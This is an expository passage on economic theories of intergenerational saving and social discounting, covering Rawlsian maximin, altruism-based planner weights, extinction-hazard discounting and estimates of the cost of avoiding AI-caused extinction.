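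This sawtooth seems odd for a theory of equality, and Arrow doubted that it matched any intuitive idea of justice. One can defend it because maximin here compares total utilities, and both sorts of generation have more total utility than they would if everyone consumed 0.5. Suga and Udagawa also show that the sawtooth follows from egalitarian axioms, one of which settles certain conflicts between groups of successive generations in favour of the group whose worst-off members are worse off. Their result makes the sawtooth harder to dismiss, but one could equally take it as evidence against measuring a generation's position by a utility that includes its feelings for its child.

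Time inconsistency is a more serious difficulty. The second generation inherits 1.167 and is supposed to consume 0.667 under the plan. If it instead applies maximin again to itself and its descendants, it will consume only 0.486, because its parent no longer counts and the worst-off generation is now its child. Everyone from the second generation on is better off with the new plan. The first generation, which saved so that its child could consume 0.667, is worse off than if everyone had consumed 0.5.

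### Does caring about utilities remove the inconsistency?

Guillermo Calvo objected in 1978 that Arrow and Dasgupta had modelled family feeling wrongly. According to the HET Website, he proved that under the one-successor recursion, maximin has a time-consistent solution in a standard growth model.

This can happen in the same simple economy. With this recursion in place of the paternalistic formula and a = 0.8, the first generation's favourite path is for every generation to save 80%. Consumption is then 0.2, 0.32, 0.512 and so on, growing by 60% a generation. Total utility grows too, so the first generation is the worst off, and maximin gives it the path it likes best. When the second generation chooses afresh, it is the worst off of those remaining, and it too wants everyone to save 80%. If the return were so low that the first generation preferred declining consumption, maximin would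 instead keep consumption constant, and a later generation with the same capital would make the same choice.

But the recursion doesn't guarantee consistency in every economy. Asheim (1988), in *Rawlsian Intergenerational Justice as a Markov-Perfect Equilibrium in a Resource Technology*, combined maximin with nonpaternalistic altruism in an economy that depends on a nonrenewable resource, and found that the best plan is time-inconsistent from some starting points. Even when parent and child rank consumption paths the same way, the parent's total utility drops out of the minimum once her generation has passed, which can change which plan is best. Asheim resolved this conflict by modeling saving as a game between generations and looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Leininger (1985), in *Rawls' Maximin Criterion and Time-Consistency*, found that the best maximin plan may or may not be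 consistent when production is nonlinear and preferences conflict over time. Calvo's result is therefore an advantage of the nonpaternalistic formula, but it depends on the technology as well as on the form of altruism.

### Saving by a rule that others also follow

Dasgupta also explored a different reading of Rawls. In Simmons's description of the original position, each person considers how much he would save in any given generation if all the others saved at the rates he had chosen. A set of rates is just if nobody, in any generation, would then want to save differently. A just set of rates is therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which each generation's choice is best given the choices of the others. One can also view this condition as a test of universalisability, meaning that a generation may follow only a rule it could accept for everyone.

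Such rates are time-consistent by construction, but Simmons points out that they may not be Pareto efficient. The equilibrium rate of 75% in the earlier family passes Dasgupta's test, although every generation would be better off if all saved 88%. People choosing a rule for everyone, without knowing their own generation, would have no reason to prefer 75% to 88%. The Nash test checks only whether anyone would depart from a rule alone, so it can show whether people will keep an agreement but not which agreement they should make.

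A declining path can also pass the test. In the Arrow–Dasgupta economy with b = 0.8, saving 4/9 of capital is an equilibrium rule. Since each unit saved becomes two, every generation passes on 8/9 of the capital it received, and consumption shrinks towards zero. The first generation gets more total utility than under the sawtooth, but every later generation gets less.

Simmons also objected that the Nash approach, like maximin, gives zero saving if generations don't care about their successors. He doubted that altruism was well enough established to build into a theory of justice. Rawls later gave up the assumption of altruism. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he proposed that the parties choose a savings principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Even a person who cares nothing for her descendants can then have a reason to accept a duty to save, since she would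 want her predecessors to have accepted it.

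## Social discounting and the value of avoiding extinction

A government that weighs a cost today against a benefit to people not yet born has to decide how much their utility should count. Economists express the answer as a social discount rate, the rate at which benefits lose weight the further in the future they occur. One part of this rate accounts for economic growth, because an extra dollar will do less for our descendants if they are richer than we are. *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change* (Kelleher 2024) gives the standard formula, in which this part equals the growth rate of consumption times a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If growth is 2% a year and that number is 1.5, this part is 3%. The other part discounts utility itself, and only this part depends on altruism.

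### Why future people might count

One view is that future people count because people alive today care about them. Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, associates this view with William Nordhaus, who takes discount rates from markets in his work on climate policy. A planner who held this view would judge policies by the present generation's total utility. For the family with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, the planner would give the consumption utility of successive generations weights of 1, 0.3, 0.27, 0.243 and so on.

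Galperti and Strulovici (2015), in *Pure Altruism and Time Inconsistency*, defend such a planner. Time inconsistency here comes from direct concern for later descendants, not from irrationality, which people often think justifies intervention. They add that a generation with such concern takes the distant future seriously. Suppose two policies leave a woman's son equally well off, but one is better for everybody after him. She is indifferent between them if she cares directly only about her son, but she prefers the one that is better for later generations if she also cares directly about them.

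The weakness of this view is that it makes the claims of future people depend on how much their ancestors happen to love them. If γ fell to zero, the planner would have no reason to leave them anything. Market rates may not even measure present concern correctly. Eden notes that if people care about one another's children, the social discount rate is lower than the market interest rate, because my saving for my daughter also pleases my neighbours, and I ignore that benefit when I decide how much to save. Kelleher makes the broader point that the rates economists infer from governments' behaviour can at best show what nations value, which doesn't make ethical argument irrelevant.

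Others hold that future people matter in their own right, regardless of who loves them. Eden counts Nicholas Stern, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill among those who hold this view. If the planner gives no generation priority, every weight is 1.

Caplin and Leahy (2000) argued in *The Social Discount Rate* that a benevolent planner will generally put more weight on future consumption than a representative person does. Ray reached a similar conclusion in *Hedonistic Altruism and Welfare Economics* (2013, revised 2018). He argued that if future generations' well-being contributes to present people's happiness, a planner should weight the future more than individuals do, even when all individuals have the same discount factor.

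### The planner's weights

Suppose a planner adds up the total utilities of successive generations with weights 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and so on. Each generation's consumption utility then contributes to the sum through that generation's total utility and that of every earlier generation.

| Source of the weight | Parent's consumption | Child's | Grandchild's | Great-grandchild's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
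| Parent's total utility | 1 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.243 |
| Child's total utility | – | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.162 |
| Grandchild's total utility | – | – | 0.36 | 0.108 |
| Great-grandchild's total utility | – | – | – | 0.216 |
| Planner's weight | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

The child's consumption gets a weight of 0.6 because it matters to the child and another 0.3 because it matters to the parent. Any positive weight on the child's total utility would make the sum exceed 0.3, so Ray's conclusion doesn't depend on these numbers.

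The planner's weights fall by a tenth at every step, which makes the planner time-consistent. Galperti and Strulovici prove that, for families with quasi-hyperbolic weights, the planner's weights on consumption utilities are 1, δ, δ² and so on if and only if the weights on total utilities are 1, α, α² and so on. This planner agrees with the first generation about every trade-off between later generations, and disagrees only about how much weight the first generation should get relative to them.

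In the earlier economy with logarithmic utility, this family saves 75% in equilibrium, whereas the planner would have every generation save 90%. The first generation would consume 10 units instead of 25, but its total utility would be about 1.8 higher than in equilibrium, and later generations would gain even more.

A planner who accepts both reasons isn't always consistent over time. Suppose each generation cares directly only about the next, with a = ½, and the planner gives total utilities weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on. The weights on consumption utilities are then 1, 1, ¾, ½, so the grandchild's consumption counts three-quarters as much as the child's. Once the parent has died and the planner applies the same weights starting with the child, the two count equally, and the planner wants to take from the child some of the consumption that the old plan allotted. The generations themselves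 would all have kept to the first one's plan. Galperti and Strulovici cite Ray's work as an example of this way of adding up utilities.

### Does the planner count descendants twice?

In the table, the grandchild's consumption gets a weight of 0.36 for the grandchild's own sake and 0.45 because the parent and child care about it. Eden attributes the objection to such double counting to Ronald Dworkin, Paul Milgrom and Itai Sher, who argue that welfare analysis should ignore preferences about other people, especially when these express moral concern. If a woman supports a policy because she thinks her grandchildren deserve it, a planner who counts both their gain and her approval counts one moral reason twice. In *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, Feng and Ke (2018) name Peter Hammond, James Mirrlees and Robin Boadway among economists who would exclude altruistic discounting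 from the planner's sum.

According to Eden, Ray replies that love for one's descendants need not be a moral opinion. Parents take pleasure in their children's happiness and feel pain at their suffering, and this utility is no different from any other. A planner who left it out would misjudge how well the parents' lives are going. This seems right about parents, but less convincing about a citizen who supports climate policy for the sake of strangers born in 2300.

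The objection also has a limited effect on policy. If the planner in the table did not count altruism, the weights on consumption utilities would be 1, 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216. The child and grandchild would still get more weight than the first generation gives them, though the great-grandchild would get slightly less. A planner who gave every generation a weight of 1 would not need to count altruism.

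### Do past generations count?

Eden builds on Ray's argument but finds that it becomes very weak once the planner also counts the dead. Suppose a parent puts a weight of 0.3 on her child's consumption, and the planner weights the two people equally. The child's consumption then gets a total weight of 1.3, and the parent's gets 1. But if the parent's own mother cared about her to the same degree, and the planner counts the mother's total utility equally, the parent's consumption also gets 1.3, so the child's no longer gets extra weight.

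Eden proves that, for any pattern of altruism, this cancellation is exact if population growth is constant and the planner doesn't discount total utilities too steeply. The planner in the table discounts them too steeply, because the planner's weights fall by 40% a generation and the family's own fall by only 10%. Going back in time, the planner's weight on each generation therefore grows faster than that generation's concern for the present fades, so the sum over all past generations is infinite. If the planner instead uses a discount factor of 0.95 on total utilities, the sum is finite, and each generation's consumption counts 0.95 times as much as the previous one's, however altruistic the family is.

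Population growth has not been constant, so Eden also estimated the effect using past population figures and United Nations projections. If the planner doesn't discount total utilities, ignoring altruism makes the social discount rate too high by at most 0.01 percentage points a year. If the planner leaves out past generations, the error is about 0.25 points over 25 years and 0.07 over a century. Even then, altruism has almost no effect on long-run discounting.

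Whether the dead should count depends on what total utility is. If it represents preferences, a planner who respects people's preferences about their own consumption has reason to respect their preferences about their descendants, even after they die. If it is an experience, as Ray supposes, nothing that happens after a man's death can affect it. If he died happy because he believed his children would prosper, their later poverty doesn't make him any less happy. Eden replies that a planner who could make binding promises would take such hopes into account, and would later act as if they still mattered. Without binding promises, the planner has less reason to do so. Ray's answer to the double-counting objection relies on treating altruism as an experience, and that view also makes it easiest to leave out the dead. His case for giving the future extra weight therefore still holds, but mainly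 for the next few generations.

### When people differ in patience

So far, every member of a generation has had the same preferences. Feng and Ke let people differ, and look for a planner who discounts at a constant rate, ignores nobody, and prefers one policy to another whenever everyone in every generation does. Earlier economists had shown that a planner who consults only the present generation can discount at a constant rate and respect unanimous preferences only by making one person a dictator. Feng and Ke show that a planner who consults all generations can meet all three conditions if the planner is patient enough.

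The family with weights 1, 0.3, 0.27 and so on illustrates why patience is necessary. Suppose the first generation can give up 1 unit of consumption utility to give the generation ten steps ahead 9 units. The first generation values those 9 units at about 1.05, so it favours the exchange. The generations in between also gain, and nobody loses. But a planner with a discount factor of 0.8 values the 9 units at only 0.97 and rejects the exchange.

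If people are biased towards the present and get utility from consumption in the same way, the planner must be more patient than the least patient person is in the long run. If their tastes differ, as they normally do, the planner must be more patient than the most patient person, because one family's utility no longer represents another's and the planner's discounting has to fit each family separately. Feng and Ke see this as support for a social discount rate near zero. But this gives a single very patient person a great deal of influence.

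Millner finds that nonpaternalistic people who differ in altruism will still agree on the rate at which to discount the distant future. Suppose half of each generation puts a weight of 0.8 on the next generation's average total utility and the other half puts a weight of 0.4, for an average of 0.6. The more altruistic half then gives the consumption utilities of the next three generations weights of 0.8, 0.48 and 0.288, and the less altruistic half gives them 0.4, 0.24 and 0.144. After the first step, both sets of weights fall by 40% a generation, because both halves care about later generations only through the next generation, whose average weight is 0.6.

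Millner proves that this agreement on the long-run rate also holds when people care directly about more distant generations. But if people differ in altruism and satisfy Galperti and Strulovici's axioms, neither individuals nor society can have quasi-hyperbolic weights. The planner's sequence of 1, 0.9, 0.81 therefore depends on everyone being equally altruistic.

### Adding the possibility of extinction

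Ray's 1987 model assumes an endless line of generations. To add an extinction hazard, suppose each generation has probability h of being the last. The generation k steps ahead exists with probability (1 − h)^k, so we multiply its weight by that probability. The result is the same whether we apply these probabilities to total utilities or to consumption utilities.

Suppose every generation that exists has a consumption utility of 1. The table gives the total value of all future generations as a multiple of the present generation's consumption utility.

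| Hazard per generation | Value to the first generation | Value to the planner with weights 1, 0.9, 0.81, … | Value with no discounting except for the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | Infinite |
| 1% | 2.7 | 8.2 | 99 |
| 5% | 2.0 | 5.9 | 19 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 4.3 | 9 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 2.6 | 4 |

The reasons for counting future people matter most when the hazard is low. With a 20% hazard, the undiscounted value is less than five times the value to the first generation, but with a 1% hazard it is about 36 times that value.

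These values also determine how much a generation should sacrifice for safety. Suppose the present generation can remove its own 10% extinction hazard, while later generations still face theirs. This makes the future one-ninth more valuable, a gain worth 0.16 units of consumption utility to the first generation, 0.47 to the planner, and 1 if the future is discounted only for the hazard.

The disagreement over saving would extend to such precautions. If the child had to give up 0.3 units to remove the hazard in its generation, it would refuse, because it values the benefit at only 0.16. But the parent would want the child to make the sacrifice. The parent gives the generations after the child 4.3 times as much weight as it gives the child, so it values the benefit at 0.47 of the child's units.

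These calculations assign nonexistence a utility of zero. In a theory of saving, the zero point of consumption utility is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every generation's utility changes nobody's choice. In these calculations, adding 5 would make survival more valuable. With logarithmic utility, a generation that consumes 25 units has a utility of 3.2, but one that consumes half a unit has a utility of −0.7, so the sum would count its existence as a loss. The formula also assumes that a parent who values her child's happiness values the child's existence in the same proportion. But a person might care about any children she has without minding whether she has them. Eden likewise warns that altruism may matter for comparing population paths even if it is irrelevant to dividing consumption between generations.

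The other assumption is that the hazard stays fixed. If it were 10% for the present generation and zero for all later generations, removing it would be worth 0.3 to the first generation and 0.9 to the planner, about twice as much as before.

### Discounting only for extinction

The infinite value in the table is an old problem for anyone who refuses to discount utility. *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern, 2018) takes up Frank Ramsey's view that such discounting is ethically indefensible. Kenneth Arrow had reluctantly accepted discounting because of an argument he credited to Tjalling Koopmans that no satisfactory ranking of all possible infinite streams of utility can treat every generation equally.

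Chichilnisky and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the cases the ranking must cover. They assume that the expected number of people who will ever live is finite, and that a life's utility has upper and lower limits. A planner can then maximize expected total utility, weighting each generation's utility by the probability that the generation will exist. They derive this "extinction discounting rule" from a version of the original position in which a person has an equal chance of becoming anyone. The rule treats all individuals equally, provided that they exist.

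A growing population can offset the hazard, because a larger generation counts for more. With a 10% hazard and 5% population growth per generation, each generation's weight is 0.945 (0.9 × 1.05) times the previous one's, and the future is worth 17 times the present instead of 9 times. If growth stayed above about 11%, the expected total population would be infinite and the rule could not be applied.

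Arrow also argued that treating generations equally requires the present one to save too much. This argument has some force in the economy with logarithmic utility, where a planner who discounts only for a hazard of 1% would have each generation save 99% of its endowment. Chichilnisky and colleagues say little about it, though they suggest that technical progress might affect it.

### Does greater danger weaken the case for prevention?

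In the table, the value of the future falls as the hazard rises. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that acknowledging extinction risk may therefore reduce the incentive to prevent it. They do not cite Ray's 1987 paper. The link between his model and extinction is an inference from the model's formulas.

Growiec and Prettner separate extinction from individual death. Suppose that each year humanity has a 0.4% chance of going extinct and a person has a 2% chance of dying from other causes. A selfish person discounts the future at about 2.4%, since either event would end her consumption. A family that values all its members equally, and in which births replace deaths, discounts at only 0.4%, because only extinction would end the family's consumption. If the extinction risk doubles, both rates rise by 0.4 percentage points, which doubles the family's rate.

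They conclude that a society that comes to believe in a higher risk becomes less patient, and so less willing to invest in reducing it. They make an exception for cases where people believe that a measure will lower the risk, but this exception doesn't cover every successful measure. A higher hazard makes it more valuable to remove the hazard permanently, but less valuable to reduce it slightly for one generation, because the future being saved will probably be shorter. For the planner with weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, cutting the present generation's hazard by one percentage point is worth 0.047 units if the hazard is 10% in every generation, and only 0.032 if it is 20%. Removing the hazard permanently is worth 4.7 units if it is 10% and 6.4 if it is 20%.

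Preventing extinction can be a good investment even at a high discount rate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) estimates how much consumption a planner would give up to avoid extinction caused by advanced AI. The planner discounts at 3% a year, which roughly halves the weight on the future every 25 years. Even if the probability of catastrophe is at the bottom of the range that AI experts give, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year. This result depends on the assumption that the value of extra consumption falls quickly as consumption rises, so that giving some up matters little compared with losing everything.
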